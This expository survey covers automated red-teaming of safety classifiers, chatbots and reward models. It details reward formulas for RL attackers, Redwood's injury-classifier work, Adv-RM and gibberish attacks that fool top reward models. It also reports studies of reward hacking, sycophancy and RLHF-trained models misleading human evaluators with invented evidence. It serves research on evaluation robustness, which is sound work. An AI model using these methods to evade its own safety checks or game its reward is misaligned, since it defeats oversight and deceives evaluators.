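The second test used a guardrail as a stand-in for a chatbot because it takes less compute to run. Chen and colleagues trained the attacker on 16,776 prompts to make Llama Guard 4, Meta's safety classifier, less confident in each prompt's correct safety label. They then used the attacker to edit harmful requests, sent the edited requests to three chatbots, and used either Llama Guard or OpenAI's moderation classifier to judge the replies.

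The transfer was weak. The trained attacker drew more unsafe replies than the untrained one in all six combinations of chatbot and judge, but in five of them the difference was only 0.4 to 5.1 percentage points, with standard errors of about 3 to 4 points. Only the sixth difference, 19.5 points against GPT-3.5-Turbo with OpenAI's classifier as judge, was clearly larger than the noise. Validation scores also predicted the final results poorly. Four versions of the attacker all left 68% of replies safe in validation, but between 2% and 22% in the later evaluation.

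### Paying for novelty

If attackers collapse because nothing in the objective favors new texts, an obvious remedy is to add something that does. Hong and colleagues' curiosity-driven method, which they tested on chatbots and other text generators, maximizes the average of

$$R(x) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)} - \lambda_E \log \pi(x) + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i(x)$$

The first two terms are the reward and the KL penalty. The third is an entropy bonus, which encourages randomness by giving more reward to texts the attacker was unlikely to write. The terms $B_i$ reward novelty. One falls as a text shares more word sequences with the attacker's earlier texts, and the other falls as the text gets closer to them in meaning.

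When the task was to continue a film review, this attacker succeeded about as often as one trained without the extra terms, but its texts were far more varied. Against instruction-following models, it succeeded more often. The entropy bonus alone did little, so most of the gain came from remembering earlier attempts.

Some of the reported successes look like false positives, in which case the attacker had found flaws in the classifier instead of the chatbot. Hong and colleagues found 196 prompts that led Llama 2, a chatbot trained to avoid toxic replies, to give replies that a classifier scored as toxic. In one of their examples, the chatbot politely tells the user that a language model cannot become a doctor, and the classifier gives this reply a 94% probability of being toxic. Another reply says that a Chinese cook has no personal life, which is arguably demeaning, but a third only denies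 that college football exists.

The novelty reward also weakens as the history grows, as Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *DiveR-CT*. The reward compares each new text with all the earlier ones. After 10,000 texts, one more copy of an unusual sentence barely changes that sentence's average similarity to the rest, so the attacker can repeat it and still receive nearly the full bonus. *DiveR-CT* compares each text only with its nearest neighbors in the history, so a recent copy affects the reward immediately.

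They also stop rewarding higher harm scores once the attacks are good enough. The attacker has to keep its average score above a threshold, and the weight on that requirement rises when the average is too low and falls when the average meets the threshold. The rest of the objective rewards variety. In their tests on chatbots, this gave more varied attacks at the same success rate and less over-optimization of the classifier's score. The idea suits attacks on classifiers particularly well, because harmful texts that score 0.05 and 0.25 both get past a classifier with a threshold of 0.30.

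### Choosing the goal separately from the attack

An attacker trained with novelty rewards has to work out for itself what to vary. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, splits the job in two. An ordinary language model first writes a long list of goals, each with a yes-or-no question for checking whether a reply achieves it. This model only has to think of different things to try, so it doesn't need to be good at attacking. The attacker then receives one goal at a time and learns to write attacks that achieve it.

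The reward multiplies together success, similarity to a sample attack for the goal, difference from the attacker's previous attempts at that goal, and a length penalty. In the multi-step version, the attacker makes five attempts in a row and receives the earlier ones as input. Beutel and colleagues noticed that attacks with different goals often used the same trick, such as asking for a satirical newspaper column. They therefore removed the part of each attack's embedding that the goals could account for, and in one version rewarded differences only in the remainder, which they treat as style.

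The target was GPT-4 Turbo, and OpenAI's moderation classifier was the general test of whether a reply was unsafe. Higher diversity scores mean more varied attacks.

| Attacker | Unsafe reply | Goal achieved | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, not trained | 1% | – | 0.24 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 96% | 0% | 0.02 |
| Curiosity | 69% | 1% | 0.08 |
| Separate goals, single attempt | 89% | 15% | 0.11 |
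| Separate goals, multi-step | 86% | 3% | 0.15 |
| Separate goals, multi-step with style reward | 79% | 3% | 0.14 |

Giving attackers separate goals produced more varied attacks than curiosity did. The success rate was also higher in these runs, though curiosity's success rate varied enormously from run to run. Human readers found the curiosity attacks fairly uniform. But the "goal achieved" column shows that the attackers mostly ignored their goals, which weakens the explanation for the improvement. The success part of the reward averaged the moderation score and the answer to the goal's question, so an attack could earn half of it by drawing any unsafe reply.

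The method worked better on prompt injection, where the attacker hides instructions in a web page or other material the chatbot reads. No general judge exists for that task, so the goal's question was the only measure of success. The trained attackers achieved 32% to 42% of their goals, compared with 2% for the prompted attacker, and their attacks were nearly as varied (0.20 to 0.21, compared with 0.23). However, training and grading used the same kind of question, and Beutel and colleagues warn that an attacker can score well by finding weaknesses in the grader.

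### Rubrics in place of a trained judge

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to goals for which no good evaluator exists during training. Given a description of the goal, a large language model (LLM) writes example requests, ways to disguise them, and a rubric that an LLM judge uses to decide whether a chatbot's reply achieves the goal. The reward is 1 for a successful attack, 0 for a failed one, and −0.2 for an output with no readable attack.

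An 8-billion-parameter model was trained this way on 15 goals, including insults, threats and profanity. On new prompts for those goals, the best version succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 33.89% before training. On six unseen goals, such as getting a chatbot to write code that relies on nonexistent software packages, it succeeded 29.35% of the time, compared with 20.87% before training. Another version, the best of those trained against Qwen3-8B, averaged 37.8% on the unseen goals.

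The gap between the two sets of results has at least two causes. The unseen goals were new, and they had different graders, mostly programs that check for specific patterns. An LLM judge graded the familiar goals using the same kind of rubric that had supplied the reward, which probably inflated the 85% figure. Success was zero on some unseen goals because the automatic prompt writer had changed the goal into something the grader wasn't checking for.

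Rubrics seemed to limit reward hacking. In earlier experiments, Padmakumar and colleagues had rewarded the attacker with a single pattern-matching program, and the attacker produced simpler attacks and exploited the program more often. They found few such cases with rubrics and varied prompts. Variety was harder to obtain, as the best trained attackers' successful attacks were slightly less varied than the untrained model's. Adding a diversity reward helped some runs but made others collapse.

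In an attack on a classifier, a judge model could also use a rubric to check that the attacker's text is harmful before the attacker is rewarded for a low harm score. The attacker would then be training against both the classifier and the judge, and it would earn the full reward for a harmless text whenever the judge wrongly labeled it harmful.

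## Why the true label is the hard part

An attack can easily change a classifier's verdict by changing what the text means, but it has found a failure only if the true label stays the same. *TCAB* (2022), a collection of attacks on text classifiers, includes one that replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic" in a negative review. A classifier that labels the altered review positive is right. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) calls an attack valid if it changes the verdict but not the true label, and tests for this by asking people to label the altered text. People often change the true label too when they write attacks. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), only 58% of the edits with which people fooled a sentiment classifier kept the original sentiment.

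An attacker needs a source of true labels, but the best automatic source is often the target itself, since a company that wants to block harmful text will usually put its best detector in the filter. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) notes that many kinds of harmful output have no agreed true label, so programs that attack chatbots use an evaluator's output instead. That can't work when the evaluator is the target, because every verdict would then be correct by definition.

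### Redwood's argument

Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research wanted a language model to write descriptions of injuries that their classifier would miss, but in an appendix they explain why they doubted it could. An attacker that did this reliably would have to be able to tell, in some sense, that its texts contain injuries. There should then be some way to extract that knowledge, for instance by training the attacker to label texts instead of writing them. This would produce a better classifier, and the developers should switch to it, which would leave the attacker with no advantage over its target.

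They tried to get around this with two classifiers trained on somewhat different data. The attacker earned a reward for a text on which the two gave very different answers, because at least one must then be wrong, whatever the true label is. For training, they tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and FUDGE, which steers a model's word choices with predictions about the finished text.

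Neither attempt showed much promise. Often the mistaken classifier had flagged a harmless text, so the attacker hadn't found a missed injury. Mode collapse was also a problem. Ziegler and colleagues didn't collect rigorous data on any of this, and they left open whether a better attempt might succeed.

### What two verdicts can reveal

The trouble with false alarms follows from the possible combinations of verdicts. Call the classifiers A and B.

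| A's verdict | B's verdict | If the text contains an injury | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | Injury | Both are right | Both raise a false alarm |
| Injury | No injury | B misses it | A raises a false alarm |
| No injury | Injury | A misses it | B raises a false alarm |
| No injury | No injury | Both miss it | Both are right |

An attacker rewarded for disagreement only has to produce a text on which the two verdicts differ. That text could be a missed injury or a false alarm, depending on the true label, and you can't tell the true label from the verdicts alone.

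False alarms can also be far more common than misses. Redwood's test set had 100,033 ordinary snippets, of which 2,447 contained injuries. At the very strict thresholds Redwood chose, its baseline and final classifiers missed two injuries each, so they disagreed on at most four of the snippets with injuries. But the baseline classifier flagged 25.5% of the harmless snippets and the final one 24.5%, so they disagreed on roughly 900 or more of those. In over 99% of their disagreements, then, one classifier had wrongly flagged a harmless snippet. The disagreement experiment used a different pair of classifiers, and an attacker doesn't write ordinary snippets, so the ratio there was surely different. Still, an attacker that starts from text like this will probably find false alarms long before it finds a miss.

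Fixing the direction helps a little. If the attacker earns a reward only when A flags a text and B passes it, B's false alarms no longer count, but A's still do. (Bukharin and colleagues later used a one-sided reward of this kind against reward models.)

Disagreement also can't reveal an injury that both classifiers miss. Software testers have run into both problems with differential testing, their term for comparing several systems. *Testing Deep Learning Models* (2022) points out that the method can't identify which system is wrong, and *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) found that it missed errors common to all the systems and flagged some correct behavior.

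Language models have many errors in common. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), the overlap is larger among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten LLM judges. The usual formula for the effective number of independent judges, with $n$ judges and average correlation $\rho$, gives

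$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.21} \approx 3.5$$

Adding more classifiers to the comparison therefore helps less than it seems to.

Disagreement is more useful for deciding which texts a labeler should look at. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) treats disagreement as strong evidence that an item deserves a look, but agreement as only weak evidence that an answer is correct. In the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler recalls that Redwood's classifier learned more per label when people labeled texts on which several classifiers disagreed. The improvement was too small to make it into the paper.

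### Proposing without knowing

In the same interview, the host, Daniel Filan, objected to Redwood's argument on the grounds that if people label what the attacker writes, those labels give the classifier new information. Ziegler agreed that the argument was perhaps "a little bit overstated" and that an attacker could be a good way to explore where the classifier is likely to be wrong. He still held the narrower claim that an attacker built from the same base model as the classifier, without much more data, shouldn't be able to reliably write text that the classifier gets wrong.

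An attacker doesn't have to be reliable if something else checks its guesses. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) completely separates guessing from checking in one of its setups. The target is a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. The attacker receives a description of the probe and writes a batch of conversations, each based on a different idea about what might fool the probe, without learning how they scored. A separate judge model labels each conversation on its own merits. The judge's labels also make it possible to tell misses from false alarms, and the model that summarizes each round's attempts leaves out whichever kind of error the attacker wasn't looking for.

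The more often an attacker's guesses are right, the fewer examples labelers have to read to confirm a failure. About one in five of Redwood's paraphrases was a real failure, so labelers had to read about five to confirm one. The baseline classifier missed injuries in two of 100,033 ordinary test snippets. If an attacker's guesses were right only that often, labelers would have to read about 50,000 to confirm one failure.

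### A slow labeler for a fast target

Redwood's argument assumes that a better judge of injuries would replace the classifier. The argument's middle step, that someone could extract a model's knowledge and turn it into labels, has become more plausible since 2022. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned models on labels they had generated themselves, with no outside supervision. On three tasks, including reward modeling, the resulting models did as well as models trained on correct labels and better than models trained on crowdworkers' labels.

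But a better judge can be too slow or too expensive to serve as the filter. Elsewhere in their paper, Ziegler and colleagues assume that people can closely examine tens of thousands of outputs during training, but not hundreds of millions after release. Training on their labels then transfers the labelers' knowledge to the cheaper classifier one failure at a time, which is the extraction the argument requires.

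The labeler can even be the same model as the target, given more time to reason. *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (Ziegler, posting as dmz, 2022) includes a passage in which two characters talk quietly in a garden until one of them suddenly and very explicitly dies. Redwood's classifier put the probability of an injury at 0.10%. Quintin Pope reported in a comment that GPT-3 also got the passage wrong when asked directly, but got it right when told to go through the text step by step. This is a single example, and Pope had to adjust the prompt because another wording often produced confused reasoning. Nate Thomas replied that a different model's success was unsurprising, since he had written the passage to fool Redwood's classifier. His point is fair, but it doesn't explain why GPT-3 failed when it had to answer immediately.

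How accurate does the labeler have to be? *Agentic Security* (2026) answers with Bayes' rule. Let $\pi$ be the share of attempts that are real successes, $\eta$ the share of real successes that the labeler confirms, and $\phi$ the share of the others that it wrongly confirms. The share of confirmed successes that are real is

$$\frac{\pi\eta}{\pi\eta + (1-\pi)\phi}$$

The work was prompted by a red-teaming program that reported many successful attacks on a chatbot, most of which turned out to be refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. Labelers that look for particular strings, as that program's did, have an $\eta$ of about 0.9 and a $\phi$ of about 0.3. On a batch like Redwood's paraphrases, with $\pi = 0.21$, only about 44% of the successes such a labeler confirmed would be real. Reducing $\phi$ to 0.01 raises that to 96%. But if only one attempt in a hundred is a real success, about half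 of the successes confirmed by even the better labeler are false. Each improvement to the target makes real successes rarer, so the labeler has to keep improving too.

These figures also assume that the labeler errs no more often on texts that get past the target than on other texts. That assumption can fail badly if the labeler and the target make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared cheap, specialized grading models with LLM judges and found that the LLM judges repeated nearly all of one cheap model's confident errors, even when set to reason at length, so passing hard cases from the cheap model to an expensive one gained little. A slow labeler is useful only where it is right and the target is wrong, and extra time doesn't guarantee that it will be right in those cases.

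People also have trouble labeling these texts. Redwood's labelers disagreed on 0.39% of ordinary snippets but on 10.2% of adversarial ones. Part of the reason is that Redwood told the contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, and the easiest way to do that is to make the injury barely detectable. In a typical example, a character's remark implies that somebody else's throat was slit the day before. Whether that counts is as much a question about the definition of injury as about the classifier. Ziegler said on AXRP that he wished the team had defined a narrow set of clear catastrophes and trained the classifier to reject a wider set around it. Borderline texts would then fall in the margin between the two, where a wrong label does less damage.

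A labeler that errs in one direction can also damage a classifier retrained on its labels. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic used prompted models to decide whether automated attacks on a guarded chatbot had succeeded. Training the classifiers on every attack that met the criteria for success made them reject too many harmless prompts. Wrong labels are one possible cause, but correctly labeled attacks that closely resemble harmless requests could have the same effect.

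### Labels from how the text was made

An attacker may not need a labeler if it can tell the label from how it made the text. For example, a harmful request is still harmful if only its spelling has changed. Hartvigsen and colleagues used a looser version of this idea for ToxiGen, labeling a statement toxic if it was written from toxic examples. That label is wrong whenever steering the text to fool the classifier also removes the toxicity.

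Labels that are right for 95% of all texts can still be wrong for most of the texts that get past the target. Suppose an attacker rewrites 1,000 harmful texts and labels every rewrite harmful, but 50 of the rewrites have accidentally lost the harm. The target catches 99% of harmful texts and passes all harmless ones. About 10 of the 950 harmful rewrites get through, along with all 50 harmless ones, so only about 16% of the labels on those 60 texts are correct. If the target improves until it catches 99.9% of harmful texts, that share drops to about 2%.

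Training an attacker on the target's score makes this worse, because the attacker learns to cause such accidents. A label assigned by construction is reliable when the change can't affect the harmful part, such as adding an unrelated paragraph and leaving the request alone, but it's only a guess when the text is freely paraphrased.

### Answers a program can check

For some tasks, a program can check the answer by running code against a set of tests or comparing the result of a calculation with the known answer. An attacker against a reward model could then search for a wrong solution that scores higher than a right one, without needing a person to judge either.

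Training an evaluator can be useful even when a program can check the answer, because the check often needs something that exists only during development, such as a reference solution. An evaluator trained on problems with answer keys might work on problems without them, and the keys would make attacks on it easy to verify. After the injury project, Redwood moved to simple tasks that a program can check, because the feedback was much faster than with contractors.

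Automatic checking doesn't extend to most of what safety filters do. No program can check whether a story contains an injury, and Ziegler chose that task partly for this reason. He said on AXRP that researchers with an automatic checker might be tempted to use it far more often than they could ask people for labels in a realistic setting. Results from checkable tasks can show how well an attacker searches, but they don't reflect the cost and uncertainty of labeling.

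### When the standard is human preference

People may mislabel text for an injury classifier, but except in borderline cases, the text either describes an injury or doesn't. A reward model predicts what people prefer, so it's less clear what would make a person's answer wrong.

Sometimes the rater has no real preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked at PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies, and found that identical content had received ratings across the entire scale. The paper attributes this to people not having much of an opinion about routine greetings or standard factual answers. A reward model that disagrees with the human ranking of two such replies hasn't made a meaningful error.

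In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how firmly people hold their preferences. Fifty participants chose the better of two chatbot responses and then explained their choice. In 200 trials, the explanation page secretly replaced the response they had chosen with the one they had rejected, and in 91% of these they didn't object. One participant rejected an answer that called Lucifer a planet, then praised it as specific and accurate. The page showed only one response, so participants had to remember the other to notice the swap. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people don't hold on to their choices than that the choices were arbitrary.

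Replacing people with LLM judges didn't solve this. When told calmly that they had chosen the other response, nine of fifteen models almost always corrected the mistake. But when the experimenter pressed them to change a choice, the typical model gave in about 91% of the time.

Unreliable preferences are also hard to spot in the finished reward model. When Wu trained reward models on data with some labels reversed, reversing 10% lowered one model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Which labels he reversed mattered more. With 30% reversed, the models still performed fairly well if the reversed pairs had a clear winner, but learned almost nothing if the pairs were close calls.

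An attacker can avoid much of this problem by ignoring close calls. If a reward model gives a high score to a response that merely repeats the prompt, the score is clearly wrong, even without a precise theory of preference. Bukharin and colleagues' stricter test also excludes close calls, because it requires the bad response to be far below average. But excluding close calls doesn't help if people consistently prefer the wrong response.

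*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) studies what happens when people approve incorrect answers. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way of training a chatbot against a reward model. The paper distinguishes three rewards: what developers want, such as a correct answer; what people approve in the time they have; and the automatic reward used in training. Human labels can correct the automatic reward when it departs from people's approval, but if people approve something incorrect, training on their labels teaches the model the error.

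They trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then gave human evaluators three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. The table shows how often the evaluators accepted a wrong output.

| Task and training reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
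| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The trained models backed wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence, and some of their wrong programs passed every test that the evaluators wrote. These models had been trained only to earn reward, not to act as attackers, and the outputs that earned it also fooled people.

How much of this happens in ordinary training is in dispute. In the ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the paper's code and found that the reward model never received the passage in the question task. The model being trained received so little of the passage that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, so it learned to sound right because it could hardly learn to be right. When Chandna and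 colleagues gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. They did this only for the general reward model and didn't repeat the human study. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, meant to reflect realistic conditions for human evaluation.

The criticism undermines the claim that standard RLHF produces this result, at least for the question task, but not the finding that people approved more of the wrong answers, which matters more for labeling. Training an attacker on a reward model's score similarly pushes its output toward sounding right, and the person checking that output may be fooled as well.

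More time would help evaluators label answers correctly. Groups of three to five people with no time limit wrote the answer key for the question task, but the evaluators had three minutes for passages that take most people about 15 minutes to read. If people working at that faster pace labeled a reward model's training data, they would mark some failures as good answers that the slower readers would catch.

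## Attackers trained by reinforcement learning against reward models

Redwood rewarded its attacker whenever two classifiers disagreed, but many of the examples the attacker found were false alarms. Bukharin and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, successfully used a version of this idea to attack reward models. Their method, Adv-RM, rewards disagreement in only one direction. It trains the attacker to write responses that the target reward model scores above its usual level and a second reward model scores very low.

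### How Adv-RM rewards the attacker

Call the target $R_1$ and the second reward model $R_2$, both rescaled so that their scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score that the target gives to ordinary responses to prompt $x$. For a response $y$, the attacker receives

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

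Bukharin and colleagues tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for the weight $\lambda$ and used a penalty $C$ of 25. The table gives worked examples for three invented responses to a prompt with a threshold of 0.

| Response | $R_1$ | $R_2$ | Reward if $\lambda = 1$ | Reward if $\lambda = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer that the target overrates | 5 | 1 | 4 | −5 |
| Bad answer that the target overrates | 1 | −3 | 4 | 31 |
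| Bad answer that both models score low | −1 | −4 | −26 | −26 |

With equal weights, the good answer gets the same reward as the bad one that fools the target, but with a weight of 10, the low score from $R_2$ dominates and the bad answer gets a much higher reward. Without the threshold, the answer that both models score low would get $-1 + 40 = 39$, the highest reward of the three, and the attacker would learn to write bad answers that the target already rejects.

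The attacker starts as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It writes four responses to each prompt, and training reinforces those that receive higher rewards than the others. Bukharin and colleagues collect the responses from the whole training run and keep only those that the target scores above $T(x)$ and whose value of $R_1 - \lambda R_2$ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses.

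### Why it works where plain disagreement did not

Bukharin and colleagues used a simulated setting to test whether disagreement between reward models tracks response quality. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward, and they trained two smaller reward models on its labels, changing only the random seed between them. The smaller models' disagreement was almost uncorrelated with the gold reward on ordinary responses (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 on the attacker's responses.

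So small disagreements are mostly noise, while very large ones usually mean the response is bad. Some of the jump in correlation may come from the wider range of values, since a quantity that hardly varies can't correlate strongly with anything. That doesn't matter to an attacker, which can search for the extreme cases.

A large disagreement still doesn't establish which model is wrong. An attacker could also earn 31 points with an excellent answer that $R_2$ badly underrates. This evidently seldom happens, probably because bad text is much easier to write than excellent text that a reward model scores three standard deviations below average. Redwood's attacker did have the corresponding problem, because harmless text that sets off a classifier is easy to write.

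Bukharin and colleagues then removed one component at a time. They measured success by their strict test, which excludes close calls.

| Version of the attack | Strict success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 92.9% |
| Without filtering | 73.3% |
| Without unequal weights | 16.4% |
| Without the threshold | 0% |

The results fit the invented example. Without the threshold, no response passed. With equal weights, the attack worked but mostly found responses on which the models differed for uninteresting reasons. Filtering matters less, and it only selects from responses the attacker has already written.

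These figures are for prompts used in training. On new prompts, the full method succeeded every time with four attempts per prompt. The word-swapping attack TextFooler never passed the strict test, even with at least 50 attempts per prompt. Rewriting responses in styles such as Shakespearean English never passed it either. Both methods only alter the surface of an existing response, which rarely makes it much worse.

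### Attacks on three leading reward models

The real targets were three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether reward models score the better of two responses higher. Four people compared the responses, using 50 samples per method, without knowing which method had produced them. An attack succeeded if people preferred the response that the target had scored lower, which is an easier test than the strict one. The "over-trained policy" is a chatbot that Bukharin and colleagues trained against a reward model for three times the duration that gave the best results.

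| Target | TextFooler | Over-trained policy | Adv-RM | Flaw that Adv-RM found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 20% | 20% | 100% | High scores for repeating the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 13% | 24% | 83% | High scores despite gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 18% | 18% | 79% | High scores for text without punctuation |

The standard errors are mostly 5 to 6 percentage points, so the gaps between Adv-RM and the baselines are far too large to be noise. LLM judges gave different rates, in one case much lower. The attacker had only 8 billion parameters, about a fortieth as many as the largest target. Its responses were not very diverse, however, so it may have missed other flaws, including worse ones.

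Bukharin and colleagues found that attacks transferred weakly at best, with some transfer involving the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models. This is limited evidence that each reward model has its own flaws, because the method itself produces part of the result. The 70B Nemotron model served as $R_2$ in the attacks on the other two targets, so any response that also fooled the 70B model earned a low reward, which made those attacks very unlikely to transfer to it. The attack on the 70B model is better evidence, because it used an in-house NVIDIA model as $R_2$ and still didn't work on the 340B model.

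### Errors that every reward model shares

Adv-RM relies on subtracting $\lambda$ times the second reward model's score, but this also steers the attacker away from responses that fool both models, a limitation Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose both models give a worthless response a score of 2. With $\lambda = 10$, the attacker's reward is $2 - 20 = -18$, so training discourages that response.

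Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that no formula using only the evaluators' scores can distinguish an excellent response from a bad one that every evaluator overrates. They write each score as the response's true quality plus the evaluator's error. If the true quality is lower by some amount and every evaluator's error is higher by the same amount, the scores stay the same. Telling the two responses apart requires outside information, such as a human label, or an assumption about how the errors behave.

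Even reward models built to differ from one another can share errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, built ensembles of five reward models, each from a base model they had pretrained with a different random seed. They trained policies against the individual models and against the ensemble's combined score. When they trained for helpfulness, about half of the ensemble policy's answers became lists, compared with roughly 8% in the human preference data. When they trained for good summaries, the summaries doubled in length and copied more of the source. When they trained for factual consistency, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer details is less likely to contain an error. All the reward models in the ensemble gave higher scores to outputs with these changes.

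Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models make the same errors once a policy has moved far from their training data. The reward models they studied were small by current standards and learned from the same human preferences, so independently developed ones may share fewer of these errors. But *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar failure with a group of language models judging solutions to math problems. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the group's approval kept rising, because the policy had found reasoning templates that most of the judges endorsed.

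The choice of $R_2$ therefore matters a great deal. Eisenstein and colleagues used one reward model to select the best of several responses, then scored that response with other reward models. Those built on the same pretrained base as the first model gave it much higher scores than those built on a different base. An $R_2$ with different pretraining from the target should therefore expose more of the target's errors, though it can't expose errors that both models share.

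Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, do without a second reward model. They argue that disagreement misses exploits such as sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy) because both reward models learned the same bias from their data. Their attacker, the Hacker, instead competes with an Auditor, a small classifier that reads the target's internal activations. The Hacker maximizes

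$$R_1(x,y) + \lambda_A \log A(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

where $A$ is the Auditor's probability that the response is genuinely good and the last term is the usual KL penalty. The Auditor's examples of good responses are ones that people preferred. Its examples of exploits are Hacker responses that meet two conditions: the target scores them above the preferred response, and their activations do not lie in the direction that leads from the rejected response to the preferred one.

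A response that every reward model overrates now counts as a valid exploit. But the formula has no term that rewards low quality, so an excellent answer would also earn the Hacker a high reward. The Auditor may also mistake an exploit for a good response if the exploit's activations lie in the preferred direction. One result suggests that the Hacker learns to exploit flaws beyond the one it trains on. When Beigi and colleagues trained a Hacker only to game coding tests, for instance by writing the expected outputs into the program, its rate of sycophancy rose from 36.2% to 58.7%.

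### Searching outside natural language

All these attackers write more or less readable text because they start as language models. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) removed that restriction by scrambling the text between the attacker and the target. The attacker writes a normal response, a fixed random table replaces each token with another from the vocabulary, apart from a few control tokens, and the reward model scores the result. The attacker is trained on that score alone, without a second reward model or a KL penalty.

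The table changes which texts the attacker is likely to produce, without adding any that it couldn't produce before. It turns fluent sentences into nonsense, so the search begins there, and training then finds which kinds of nonsense score well. The table also solves the labeling problem with almost no extra work. An attacker would have to learn the whole table in reverse to produce a good answer, so practically everything that reaches the reward model is gibberish by construction.

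The main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2. An attack succeeded if it scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested 100 prompts with eight responses each.

| Text sent to the reward model | Mean score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Scrambled text before training | −18.15 | 1.1% |
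| Scrambled text after training | +43.78 | 100% |

When asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the trained attacker produced repeated programming terms such as "Enumeration" and "Concat", mixed with fragments of several languages. The reward model scored this text at 43.75 and GPT-5's story at 30.63.

In a second version, Zhang and colleagues replaced the random table with the Llama vocabulary, decoding the Qwen attacker's token numbers into the different words those numbers stand for in Llama. This version succeeded 97.6% of the time. Against a reward model built on Qwen, the two versions succeeded 92.9% and 97.9% of the time, so the weakness isn't limited to one model. The random tokens show that nonsense doesn't score well in general, so training had to find particular patterns.

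### Would a policy ever write it?

The gibberish attack shows that a top benchmark rank does not limit how wrong a reward model can be about text unlike its training data. This matters wherever outsiders can submit any text for scoring, although a simple check that the text is readable would probably stop most such attacks.

It is weaker evidence about the training of chatbots. A policy can exploit a flaw only if it happens to produce text that triggers the flaw, and chatbots don't normally answer in strings of programming terms. The scores also suggest that this flaw is hard to reach. When Zhang and colleagues truncated the Qwen attacker's responses, every version up to 1,792 tokens scored below GPT-5's average. The mean score jumped from about 7 to over 30 only when they restored the last 256 tokens.

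Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested the general point with LLM judges that mark answers to math problems as correct or incorrect. Some of these judges accept absurd answers, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". Lyu and colleagues defined a flaw's exposure as the number of rewarded exploits that training can expect per step:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

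$N$ is the number of responses per training step (256 in their runs), $\hat{p}$ is how often the starting policy writes the pattern, and FPR is how often the judge wrongly accepts it. A pattern that appears in 2% of responses and passes 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3.1. One that appears in 0.3% of responses and passes 90% of the time has an exposure of only 0.7, even though the judge is more likely to accept it when it appears.

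The starting policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, wrote something resembling one of the 14 known patterns in 19 of 174,760 responses. When trained without further preparation, it exploited no flaws in 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns in its fine-tuning data at different rates and trained it against seven judges. The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of the main runs. The first flaw it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6. A list of inputs that fool a judge is thus a poor guide to what training will exploit unless it includes an estimate of how often the policy writes them.

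There are two reasons not to dismiss rare failures on these grounds. First, exposure predicted which flaw appeared first, but not which one dominated by the end of training. In three of four runs with two planted patterns, a pattern with a low initial exposure but a higher acceptance rate had replaced the first by then. Second, these judges gave only a pass or a fail, whereas a reward model gives partial credit. A policy could therefore reach strange text by small steps, each scoring slightly higher than the last, as the gibberish attacker did. A KL penalty discourages this, but some training runs no longer use one.

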